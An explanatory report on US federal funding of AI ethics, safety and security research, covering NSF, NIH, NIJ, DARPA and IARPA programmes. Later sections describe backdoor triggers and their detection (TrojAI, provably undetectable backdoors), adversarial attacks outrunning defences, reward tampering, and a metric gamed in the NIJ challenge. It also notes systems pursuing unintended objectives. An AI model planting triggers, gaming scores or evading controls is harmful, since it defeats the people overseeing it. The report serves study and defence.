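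NSF announced a second competition in April 2025, with $12 million for about 31 awards, according to HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*, a commercial listing of federal grants. The subjects were the same, but one goal changed from empowering communities, "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations", to take part in developing technology to empowering "all Americans". That spring, NSF also cancelled more than 1,700 existing grants, by the count in AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025). NSF has since marked the programme's page as archived.

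### An institute for AI in law and society

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) is the largest single award in this field. NSF and NIST launched it in 2023 with $20 million, the same amount that NSF and Amazon promised for the whole fairness programme. The University of Maryland leads it with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University, and its members include computer scientists, engineers, lawyers and social scientists. An award this large can keep such a group together for years. It also lets the institute choose many of the individual studies itself, after NSF's reviewers have judged the overall plan.

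It does this partly through seed grants, small awards that help a new team collect enough evidence to apply for more money elsewhere. In August 2026, the institute announced its fourth round, in which five teams shared just over $515,000 in grants of $40,000 to $160,000 (Ventsias, 2026).

A study of local government comes closest to the genome programme's idea of ELSI research. Joseph Dunne, Katie Shilton and Jwan Khisro will use case studies in Maryland and Washington, D.C., to examine how officials put broad principles such as "trustworthy AI" into daily practice, how they involve the public, and who is responsible for mistakes. They plan to write guidance for other cities and counties.

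Two of the teams will study trust. David Broniatowski and Valerie Reyna will use reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. They want to know why people who read about the same failure react differently, and whether an explanation that fits a person's values restores trust better than technical detail does. Julia Mendelsohn and Charlotte Vaughn will analyse the words people use about AI in open-ended survey answers, which could reveal doubts that a five-point scale misses.

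A team led from Morgan State will develop a four-course certificate in responsible AI for public health, with students helping to design it. In the fifth project, which is in engineering, Nan Wu and Peng Wei will build smaller, faster AI models so that drones flying over cities can predict hazards in time, and will test the models in simulation. This is safety research by the usual definitions, but it is also partly capability research because the drones should perform better. The project is part of an institute for law and society, so an award's label can be a loose description of the work it funds.

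The director of TRAILS, the Maryland computer scientist Hal Daumé III, says the institute has moved attention from the accuracy of models to their use by people and institutions. *Anti-Stereotypical Predictive Text Suggestions Do Not Reliably Yield Anti-Stereotypical Writing*, a 2024 study he published with Connor Baumler, had 414 people write short stories while a language model suggested words. In some cases writers accepted suggestions more readily when these matched a common social stereotype. Suggestions that went against the stereotype sometimes changed the stories, but not nearly enough to remove the bias. Measuring only the model's suggestions would have missed the bias that remained in the stories.

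### Ethics inside medical and criminal justice projects

NIH has tried a third arrangement, in which ethics specialists work within a technical project and are paid from its budget. In 2022 it announced $130 million over four years for Bridge2AI, a programme to produce medical data that researchers can use to train AI systems. Four teams are collecting data on diabetes, intensive care, the human voice and the inner structure of cells. NIH required each team to work on ethics as well as collecting data and setting standards. The $130 million covers all of this work, so it is a poor measure of how much NIH spends on ethics research.

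Under this arrangement, the ethics work can change the product before its release, whereas advice from an outside scholar with a separate grant might come too late. The diabetes team plans to recruit 4,000 people, balanced by race and ethnicity, sex and severity of disease, because a system that learns mostly from one group may work badly for others. Voice recordings can identify the speaker, so the voice team's first public release, with data from 306 people, included measurements and images derived from the recordings but not the recordings themselves.

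The drawback is that ethics staff who depend on a project's budget are less independent. They are badly placed to say that the project should not go ahead, and they are unlikely to study whether hospitals should buy the resulting products.

The National Institute of Justice has funded both AI tools and research on their fairness. It paid Purdue University to develop AI for supervising people on parole, and in 2021 it ran a competition, with $723,000 in prizes, to predict which of more than 25,000 people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again. It then offered grants in 2025 for evaluating AI in the justice system.

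Part of the prize money rewarded fairness as well as accuracy. The institute compared the false positive rates for Black and white people, counting anyone with a predicted risk of 50% or more as likely to be arrested. It then multiplied an accuracy score by a score that fell as the gap between the two rates grew.

George Mohler and Michael Porter described a flaw in the formula in *A Note on the Multiplicative Fairness Score in the NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (2021). Only about 29% of the people were arrested again in the first year, so few predictions reached 50%, and a contestant could lower those few to just under it. The model would then predict that nobody would be arrested, make no false positives in either group and get a perfect fairness score, with little loss of accuracy. In Mohler and Porter's tests, this did as well as more sophisticated methods or better. The institute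 meant the formula to reward fairness, but it rewarded a model that would be useless to a parole officer deciding whom to help first.

### Ethics as a duty in every proposal

NSF received about 55,000 proposals a year at the time of the last fairness competition, and all of them had to address Broader Impacts as well as Intellectual Merit. The Broader Impacts criterion covers the "potential to benefit society", and NSF's examples are all benefits, such as better science teaching, public engagement, national security and economic competitiveness. A researcher who proposes a better way to recognise faces in a crowd can satisfy the criterion with a summer school for local teenagers, without discussing how the police might use the method.

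*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence on how scientists respond to such requirements. Some welcome NSF's broader impacts criterion because it makes them think about the effects of their work. Others find it confusing, burdensome or out of place, and critics have repeatedly said the statements are poor. Prunkl and colleagues think applicants have little incentive to be candid about harm, since funders ask mainly about benefits.

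Asking applicants directly about harm is not enough. In a British experiment that Prunkl and colleagues describe, a research council told applicants in nanoscience to submit a register of the risks of their work, including any effects on society. Very few applicants mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had no guidance on assessing impacts and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who dealt with larger risks had brought in specialists from other fields.

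That result is relevant to the CHIPS and Science Act, which requires NSF applicants to address foreseeable risks to society. The British applicants received much the same instruction and mostly failed to carry it out. It was one competition in one field, and AI researchers may do better because newspapers now report the misuse of their work. But the result suggests that the new requirement will achieve little unless applicants also get guidance and money to bring in someone who knows the subject.

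It may also help to have qualified people read the answers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering both harms and benefits. Reviewers could flag papers on ethical grounds, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a group of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. These are tiny numbers for a conference of that size, but the process had consequences for 11 papers. A funder could ask for changes before the work starts, whereas a conference reviews it only once it is finished.

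## The National Science Foundation's safety research grants

NSF asks every applicant to describe their project's effects on society. In 2023 it also opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that funded only research on the safety of AI systems. The programme had $20 million for two rounds of grants, some of it from private donors, and has since closed. NSF also funds research on safe and secure AI through its cybersecurity programme, a few large centres and its ordinary computer science grants.

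### A two-year programme

NSF published the call in February 2023 with two partners, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, advised Good Ventures on its grants. It recommended $5 million for the NSF programme and classed the grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

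A more immediate concern, the dangers of robots and other autonomous machines, prompted NSF's programme, according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), an account of a meeting of NSF grantees and other researchers.

The plan was to spend $10 million on about nine awards in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Up to five would be "Foundation" projects of at most $800,000 each over three years, and up to four would be "Synergy" projects of at most $1.5 million each over four years. Nine awards at the maximum would have cost $10 million. For comparison, NSF now says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI.

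NSF (2023) announced the first round of grants, $10.9 million for 11 projects, on 31 October 2023. Most projects concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or other machines that act in the physical world. Two dealt mainly with generative AI. A Harvard team wanted mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned algorithms to check and enforce safety rules on the output of such systems.

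The original budget left about $9 million for a second round, with a deadline in January 2024. Awards to Purdue University and Georgia Tech from that round run from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO, a website for researchers on software-controlled machines. The Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, had already described the January deadline as final. NSF has since archived the programme's page, which lists no later call.

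The grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. Most came from control theory, research on software-controlled machines or formal methods, which uses logic to prove properties of programs. According to the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the organisers wanted to broaden the programme's scope and invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory.

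Alur and colleagues called for a research programme that would bring these groups together. They argued that government should pay because companies give safety a lower priority when it is hard to make money from it. Many of the people making this case would receive the money. The argument is weaker for products such as cars, since a carmaker loses sales and lawsuits when its cars crash. It is strongest for general methods of proving systems safe, since these are the kind of shared benefit that the 2016 national plan expected companies to neglect.

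### What applicants had to promise

NSF defined a learning-enabled system as one that contains machine learning, meaning software that learns from data instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Self-driving cars and programs that flag suspicious bank transfers both qualified. The definition also covered general-purpose models that other developers build on, which made research on chatbots eligible.

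For NSF, safety meant that a system would not behave undesirably once in use. Undesirable behaviour included obvious failures, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and "silent failures", which are harder to notice. A system fails silently if it reports high confidence about something unlike anything in its training data, or if it is "competently achieving unintended objectives". For example, a warehouse robot might learn to meet its delivery target by throwing parcels.

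Researchers usually evaluate a machine learning system by counting its mistakes on a fixed set of test examples. NSF considered this weak evidence for high-stakes uses, because real conditions can differ from anything in the test set. It also accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input might be impossible. Researchers could instead generate test conditions systematically from environments that were "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)", and monitor the system after release for unforeseen hazards. In some cases they might also need to study the inside of a model to find behaviour that testing had missed.

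Every proposal needed four separate sections, and NSF returned any that lacked one without review:

- Components: which parts of the system learn, and why they suit it.
- Rationale: what safety means for the whole system, in plain language but precisely enough to check, and why it matters.
- Safety plan: the conditions under which the system should be safe, and a technique, at least partly automated, for establishing how safe it is.
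- Validation: how the team would test that technique, through simulation, prototypes and actual systems.

A team working on a hospital delivery robot, for example, would have to make a specific claim rather than just promise that the robot would avoid patients. It might claim that the robot would stay at least half a metre from people in 99.9% of trips when the floor was dry and the lights were on. The team would then need a method for checking that figure and a plan for testing the method. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

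A safety guarantee applies only under its stated conditions, so one that covers a hospital robot on dry floors doesn't cover it after a spill. Requiring applicants to state these conditions at least lets the hospital know when to stop relying on the robot.

NSF also ruled out projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better general performance, as well as all research on protecting systems against adversaries. The second exclusion is odder, because participants at the 2025 meeting counted resistance to attack as one of three types of safety. The other two were keeping a machine out of dangerous states and making it behave in ways that people can understand and trust. NSF probably excluded research on adversaries because it already had a programme for computer security.

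### What the projects did

One project, shared by the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University, is about the computation needed to verify that neural networks are safe. A verification program takes a range of possible inputs to a network and calculates every output that could result. If none of them is dangerous, the network is safe for that range. But the calculation becomes very slow as networks grow.

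Weiming Xiang of Augusta University described, in a set of progress slides, replacing one large neural network with several small ones. Each small network handles part of the possible inputs, and a set of rules determines when one takes over from another. He tested this on recordings of human handwriting, which the networks learned to reproduce as movements. The single network had 200 artificial neurons in its hidden layer, and each small one had 20. For five shapes, the slides give computation times of 0.08% to 3.6%, but do not state what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of the single network's time, checking became between about 28 and 1,250 times faster. For at least one shape, the calculated range of outputs was also tighter, which matters because a loose estimate can make a safe system look dangerous.

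These large gains came on a small problem. A network with 200 neurons is much smaller than the models in a self-driving car, and dividing up the inputs may be much harder when they come from a camera rather than a pen. Xiang also used the method to predict the movements of a six-joint industrial robot. He reported the best accuracy in the comparison and called it a "bonus", so a project that NSF chose for safety also improved performance.

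The same team studied what happens when engineers shrink a network to fit on a cheaper chip. They may do this by storing its numbers less precisely or by deleting some of its connections. Even if the small network makes as few mistakes on average, it could behave very differently on one important input. The team therefore looks for the largest difference between the two networks, which it calls the maximal discrepancy:

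ρ = max ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖, over all inputs x in a set X

Here f₁ is the original network and f₂ is the compressed one. Suppose engineers have proved that the original's steering output always stays at least 0.3 units from a dangerous value. If ρ is 0.1, the compressed network's output is guaranteed to stay at least 0.2 units away, so the engineers do not have to repeat the whole proof. Xiang's team applied the measure to eight standard compression methods on two image-recognition networks, then retrained the compressed networks to bring them closer to the originals.

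Other grantees look for failures instead of proving that there are none. In the CRASH project at the University of Virginia, researchers train a program to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so that it does not fail the same way again. NSF's description calls these scenarios "adversarial", but there is no attacker, so the project was within the rules. Researchers on the Purdue project, from the second round, also test self-driving software in near-collisions, but they examine its separate modules to find and repair the one at fault. Testing only the car's outward behavior can show that it braked late, but cannot easily show whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her and planned badly.

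A third approach is to choose better training data. Nikolai Matni, who works with George Pappas on a project at the University of Pennsylvania, told the university's GRASP Lab that some data are more useful for safety than others. His example was a four-legged robot that mostly walks on flat ground. Thousands more hours of walking on flat ground would probably teach it little about slipping on ice. The team wants to define "safety rich data" and work out how much of it a robot needs.

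Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received the $400,000 Georgia Tech grant. His team combines two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In one kind, the system builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it, while in the other it learns directly which actions bring rewards. The team uses the model to predict how well a safe course of action will work, then adjusts the actions. Vamvoudakis also has $480,000 from the Army Research Office to study autonomous machines that face an enemy, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, a project the NSF programme could not have funded.

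Few of these projects had reported much by the 2025 meeting, so it is too early to judge them by their results. Alur and colleagues acknowledged that formal proofs are hard to obtain for large systems, and that statistical guarantees are easier but can miss rare events and may fail when conditions change. A monitor that watches a system in use often has no correct answer to check the system's output against. Too much caution can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes hard for every shadow is likely to be hit from behind.

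### The foundations' part

In this kind of co-funding, the donor gives money to NSF, which adds its own and distributes the total as ordinary federal grants. Open Philanthropy's $5 million equalled a quarter of the programme's planned budget. NSF ran the peer review and made the decisions. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

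However, the two organisations could observe the review process and see proposals, panel summaries and anonymised reviews. They also received the grantees' annual and final reports. Amazon saw no proposals or reviews in the fairness programme but dealt directly with the winners, whereas the safety grantees dealt only with NSF.

The case for such a partnership is that it brings in more money and can help start a field. An agency official who wants to fund a new subject has to take the money from an old one, and a gift makes this easier to defend. Federal peer review also attracts established engineers who might never apply to a foundation known for its worries about advanced AI. The foundation gains the use of NSF's reviewers and its system for checking how universities spend their grants.

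The case against the gift is partly that a donor can influence the subject of research even if it has no vote on the winners. If the $20 million included the gift, as seems likely, each private dollar came with three public ones, and voters had no say in the donor's priorities. Yochai Benkler's complaint about Amazon, that a funder can frame the questions, applies here too. Good Ventures did not sell AI systems, but Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which does. An agency may also treat a new subject as the donor's project and drop it when the gift runs out. NSF's programme ended after the two years originally planned, but this does not show that the gift was the reason.

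Open Philanthropy's influence on the awards looks small. It may have encouraged the call's references to unintended objectives and to reverse-engineering a model's "internal logic", which reflect concerns common among people who worry about advanced AI. But most of the money went to research on robots, vehicles and control systems, which engineers had studied for decades, and the first round seems to have done little to turn NSF towards the risks of superhuman AI. Open Philanthropy's access to proposals is harder to defend, because unsuccessful applicants might later ask it for money.

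### Attacks on machine learning

NSF's main programme for computer security is Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace. It covers many subjects, including encryption, online privacy and attacks on machine learning. Its best-known award in this area went to the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which started in 2018 with about $10 million over five years. Pennsylvania State University led it, with partners that included Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley.

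The centre had three lines of work. The first was to defend trained models against deceptive inputs and to measure the resources such attacks require. The second was to measure how well models withstand deliberate corruption of their training data, and to develop training methods that resist it. The third was to study how people might abuse systems that generate realistic fake content, a subject that attracted far less attention in 2018 than it does now.

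NSF also funds smaller projects on attacks. Avimanyu Sahoo of the University of Alabama in Huntsville received $299,969 to study how an attacker could disrupt a controller by tampering with its rewards, according to Gigax in *UAH Researcher Receives NSF Grant to Safeguard Cyber-Physical Systems*. For example, a controller for a local power grid might learn from a signal that rises when supply matches demand. Someone who can alter that signal can teach the controller to unbalance supply and demand without changing its code.

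Fanxin Kong's project, described in CPS-VO's *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, deals with systems that learn under safety limits. Such a system may respect its limits in normal use and still be open to attack, during or after learning. The safety programme did not cover this vulnerability.

Andrew Clark at Washington University in St. Louis has a $454,202 grant for work on keeping autonomous systems safe whether a sensor breaks or someone hacks it, according to WashU's *Clark to enhance safety of autonomous systems, even when under attack*. The machine may receive the same false reading in both cases, so one defence could handle both. But sensors usually break at random, whereas an attacker chooses the worst moment. A claim that a car is safe in 99.9% of cases means little if someone can deliberately cause the other 0.1%, so a proof of safety against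 accidents does not automatically cover attacks.

### Access to large models

Researchers who want to know why a model behaves as it does need to see the numbers it computes between the question and the answer. The companies that run the strongest commercial models generally sell access only to the answers. Some developers publish their models in full, but running the largest ones takes several expensive processors, which most university laboratories cannot afford.

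In 2024 NSF awarded $9 million to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service led by the computer scientist David Bau. The service keeps large published models running on powerful computers. A researcher writes a short experiment on an ordinary laptop and sends it to the service, which runs the model, records or changes the internal values the researcher specified, and returns the results. Many people can share one copy of a model, so each pays far less than they would running it alone.

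In one common experiment, a researcher gives a model a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum, and asks which city each landmark is in. The researcher then copies some of the internal values from the first run into the second. If the model now puts the Colosseum in Paris, those values probably carry the information about location. Repeating this for different parts of the model can show roughly where it processes a fact.

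Alur and colleagues objected that some research of this kind is limited to toy examples, and that findings from one model may not apply to another. A shared service helps with both problems by letting a team repeat an experiment on several large models. It does not help with models that companies keep private. An attacker could also use the findings to identify which part of a model to disrupt.

NSF and the Energy Department have also backed safety and security projects through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which mainly provides computing and data instead of cash. NSF's goals for these projects included testing AI systems, making them easier to interpret and reducing their vulnerability to attack, according to Drexel Magazine's *Guardrails for AI Technology*. An early project at Drexel University uses algorithms inspired by the brain to make large language models more transparent.

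### Institutes and ordinary grants

NSF's AI Research Institutes usually receive up to $20 million over about five years. TRAILS, the institute for AI in law and society, focuses mainly on trust. ACTION focuses on security, and the University of California, Santa Barbara, has led it since 2023 with support from the Department of Homeland Security and IBM. Its researchers mainly develop AI programs that help defend computer networks, for instance by spotting intruders and suggesting responses. This is largely research on using AI for security, so counting ACTION's whole budget as research on the security of AI would be a mistake.

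The word "trustworthy" doesn't reliably identify safety research either. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) describes all $655 million requested for AI as advancing "trustworthy AI", including better perception, learning and reasoning, which are mostly capabilities.

The safety programme has closed, but researchers in the field can still apply to NSF's general programmes. One of these, Robust Intelligence, gave the University of Massachusetts Amherst $599,969 to study what human preferences mean, according to AI Analytics' *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment*. Companies often train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for answers like the preferred ones. This assumes that people choose the better answer. If they choose the one that sounds more confident, the model learns to sound confident. In the grant's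 abstract, the researchers argue that such methods make very strong assumptions about what a preference means.

NSF also funds safety research through its award for early-career scientists. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon University won a five-year grant to study how robots can stay safe in homes, streets and hospitals (Lindahl, 2025). She wants to prevent more than collisions, since a robot could also hand a patient the wrong medicine.

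These grants show that safety research at NSF did not depend on one programme. But general programmes do not require applicants to state the conditions under which a system is safe, or to later submit a plan for testing that claim. Safety proposals there also compete with proposals to make AI more capable, which reviewers may prefer.

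## Defence and intelligence programmes on explainable and robust AI

NSF's safety programme excluded research on adversaries. Defence and intelligence agencies have a strong reason to fund this research, because enemies will try to make military AI systems fail. Since 2017 DARPA and IARPA have run programmes on explaining AI decisions, keeping autonomous machines safe, and protecting models against deception and hidden tampering. In June 2026 DARPA and NSF announced a joint programme, AI Forge, to study similar problems in the most advanced models.

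DARPA reports in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* that it has spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018 through its AI Next campaign. The campaign funded many kinds of AI research, so only part of the money went to the programmes described here.

### How a DARPA programme runs

A DARPA manager usually divides a programme into "technical areas" and hires several teams to work on the main problem at the same time. Another team, often a government laboratory or a contractor that builds nothing else for the programme, writes the tests and runs them on all the systems. The programme runs for a few years in phases of roughly one to two years. Between phases, the manager can drop a weak team or make the test harder. When the term ends, funding stops, and the results survive only if a military service, a company or other researchers take them up.

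DARPA programmes differ from a set of NSF grants mainly in using a common test. Ten university teams with separate grants can each report success on data they chose themselves, which makes their methods hard to compare. Under DARPA, all ten would be tested on the same data with the same scoring rule. However, teams learn to do well on that particular test, so its design matters a great deal.

### Explainable AI

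The Explainable AI programme ran from May 2017 to 2021, first under David Gunning and then under Matt Turek. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their decisions to users, show their strengths and weaknesses, and let users predict their behaviour. Eleven teams built such systems. A twelfth, at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

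The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In one, an analyst uses AI to sort through images or other data and has to decide which of its findings to trust. In the other, an operator has to decide when to rely on an autonomous machine. DARPA judged explanations by their effect on people, including whether users understood the system better, trusted it to the right degree and did the task better.

An Oregon State University team tested explanations of a program that played a simple strategy game (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*). The team divided 124 people into four groups. One group saw a map highlighting the parts of the screen that influenced each move. Another saw bars showing the rewards the program expected from each option, broken down by type. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The researchers then scored people's descriptions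 of how the program made its choices. Only the group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better than the group with none.

Gunning, Turek and two colleagues summed up the programme in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). About 12,700 people took part in its later user studies, but researchers supervised only about 1,900 of them, and most of the rest worked alone online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. Some explanations took so much effort to read that people performed worse. Gunning and his colleagues concluded that no single type of explanation suits everyone, since a programmer fixing a model and a soldier using it need to know different things.

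Gunning and Turek were judging their own programme, and the finding that users like explanations is weak evidence that explanations help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations brought no further gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which for a military user could be worse than having no explanation.

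### Assured Autonomy

Engineers normally certify an aircraft or vehicle before anyone uses it, assuming it will keep behaving as it did in tests. A machine that relies on a neural network may meet untested conditions. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began about a year after Explainable AI, therefore aimed to provide continued assurance while the machine operates, backed by mathematical proof where possible, according to Longterm Wiki's *DARPA Assured Autonomy Program*.

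One test case was an aircraft that steers itself on the ground, with a neural network that estimates its distance from the centre line using camera images. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) left the network unchanged and surrounded it with conventional software that engineers could verify. Several independent monitors check whether the aircraft is operating safely, and if it is not, a simpler and more trustworthy part of the system takes over. In the team's demonstration, the aircraft stayed safe even when the network had defects.

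This approach avoids having to prove that a large network is always right, which is usually impossible. But the monitors need reliable information of their own, and there must be a safe action to fall back on. An aircraft can stop on the ground but not in the air, and a military vehicle that stops under fire may be in more danger.

### Defences against deception

DARPA opened Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to address adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that a model produces a wrong output. Researchers had proposed many defences, but most failed once attackers adapted to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and found ways round all of them. They chose the 13 as instructive examples, so the result isn't a failure rate for the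 whole field, but the defences' inventors had tried to attack them and missed the weaknesses.

GARD's teams worked on a theory of why models are vulnerable and on defences that would work against whole classes of attack. A separate group built the tests. Its members were the contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, the University of Chicago, Google and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The group published software that runs many attacks against a defence under repeatable conditions, so that a team can no longer choose only the attacks it expects to survive.

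MITRE also tested attacks outside the laboratory. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) printed patterns designed to make an image-recognition system report objects that were not there, and photographed them in public places. Their collection, *APRICOT*, has more than 1,000 photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. They found it possible but hard to fool a system reliably under these conditions, and several methods could detect the printed patterns. Physical attacks are therefore harder than laboratory experiments suggest, at least when attackers use printed patterns and cannot control the camera's position.

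GARD's most durable products seem to be these tools for testing defences, although the programme was named for guaranteeing robustness. Nobody has yet found a general defence that guarantees correct answers from a large model however it is attacked.

### Hidden tampering

IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with tampering before a model reaches its user. Someone who can alter the training data could teach a model a hidden response to a particular signal, called a trigger. For example, a system that reads road signs could work correctly until it sees a stop sign with a small yellow square on it, which it then reads as a speed limit. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this because the tester does not know what the trigger is. This is a concern for intelligence agencies because they may use models that outsiders trained.

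NIST ran the tests in rounds. It gave the teams a large set of models, about half of them with hidden triggers, and told them which ones. The teams then wrote programs to detect tampering and sent them to NIST, which ran them on models the teams had never seen. For each model the program had to give the probability p that someone had tampered with it. NIST scored the answer with a standard measure called cross-entropy:

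loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the model has a trigger and 0 if it does not, and a lower loss is better. A program that answers 50% every time has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. IARPA's goal was half of that, about 0.35, which a program would get by always assigning a probability of about 71% to the right answer. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A program that puts the chance of a trigger at 1% when the model has one gets a loss of 4.6 for that model.

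One way to find tampering is to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the smallest pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer to many different pictures. If a tiny pattern is enough, someone has probably planted it. But a trigger might make the model mistake only one kind of object for one other kind, and a model that recognises 40 kinds has 1,560 such pairs to search. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), by Shen, Liu and colleagues at Purdue University, presents a method that shortens the search by spending a little time on every possibility and then concentrating on the most promising. The paper reports results on more than 4,000 models from the first four rounds, which put the method at the top of NIST's ranking at the time.

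A high score shows that a program can find the kinds of trigger that NIST's staff planted, but a real attacker may choose another kind. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a trigger that nobody can find efficiently by testing the model's answers. For certain simple types of model, even full access to the model's internals does not help. Real attackers may never go to that trouble, but a clean result from a detector can't prove that a model is safe, so agencies also need to know where a model came from and who trained it.

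### Guarantees, attacks and human judgement

DARPA's AI Quantified programme, which dates from 2024, aims to replace average test scores with mathematical guarantees about what a model can do. It starts with performance on a specific problem and extends to classes of problems, where a theory would have to predict when a model will succeed or fail. This is the hardest of DARPA's AI safety goals, because a theory that holds for one problem may not hold for a slightly different one, and even the companies that build large models often learn what the models can do only by trying them.

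Another programme, DARPA's CLARA, aims to make AI more reliable by combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions by explicit logical steps that people can check. Teams have to release their software openly, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. The programme exists because the difficulty of explaining and verifying machine learning has slowed its adoption in critical military uses.

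SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) covers systems that the military already has or will soon get. Its researchers are assembling an exemplary red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses, for AI in aircraft and ground vehicles. GARD's researchers mostly attacked models in software. SABER's red team has to attack a whole aircraft or vehicle, where the AI may be only one of several ways to detect a target and a person may notice that something is wrong. An attack that defeats the model could therefore have no effect on the mission, and a failure that looks minor in the laboratory could be serious in the field.

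Two programmes are closer to ELSI research. The first, ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), began in 2024 with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. They are to develop ways to measure how ethically difficult a situation is for an autonomous system, and how ready a system is to handle it. They are not building weapons. Finding an enemy vehicle in an empty desert, for example, should be an easier case than finding one near a crowded market. Such measures would let officials say that a system is fit for the first case but not the second.

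DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, studies decisions on which trained people disagree, mainly triage, where medics decide which casualties to treat first. Because experienced medics can reasonably make different choices, a test cannot just count right answers. The researchers try to identify the qualities that guide a trusted medic's choices, such as willingness to take risks, and then adjust an algorithm to match them. DARPA planned to show medical professionals the algorithm's choices, without saying whether a person or a machine had made them, and test whether they would hand decisions over to the algorithm.

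Willingness to delegate is a sensible measure if the military has already decided to delegate. But a medic might trust an algorithm because it shares the medic's prejudices, and nobody can hold an algorithm responsible for a death. ASIMOV has a similar limit. It can show whether a weapon meets the standard set by military values and existing defence policy, but opponents of autonomous weapons mostly dispute that standard.

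### AI Forge and its 15 challenges

DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, in collaboration with CAISI, after the AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a programme. Unlike the earlier programmes, it concerns "frontier" models, the most advanced that companies have built, and those companies take part in it.

The argument for public funding is the usual one, that companies will neglect this work. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the report that sets out the research agenda, lists some requirements that matter far more to the military than to most customers. Systems may have to make life-or-death decisions, act faster than people can supervise them and work with old equipment. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme at DARPA, adds in his slides for a conference talk, *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), that universities study a broad range of subjects but lack computing power,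 while companies have it but focus more narrowly.

The case for public funding is strongest for needs that few private customers share, such as separating information by classification level, and weaker for protection against hijacking, which customers of any AI product want.

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. They agreed on 15 challenges, five in each of three areas.

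| AI interpretability | AI control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find which internal mechanisms cause a decision, and use them to predict behaviour | Build models that know when they are unsure and ask a person | Limit the damage from tampered training data |
| Trace failures that emerge over many steps, without seeing inside the model | Record where each part of a system came from, including parts that AI produced | Defend against attackers, including AI, that probe a system and adapt |
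| Generate explanations automatically and check that they are true | Keep AI agents within set limits | Protect groups of AI agents when an enemy has taken over some of them |
| Explain why an agent took a series of actions | Correct an agent's course while it is working | Protect systems that go on learning in use |
| Judge scientific results from AI that surpasses human experts | Develop tests that predict how an agent will behave in real use | Agree on credible measures of robustness |

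An "agent" here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for instance by planning, using other software and remembering what it has done.

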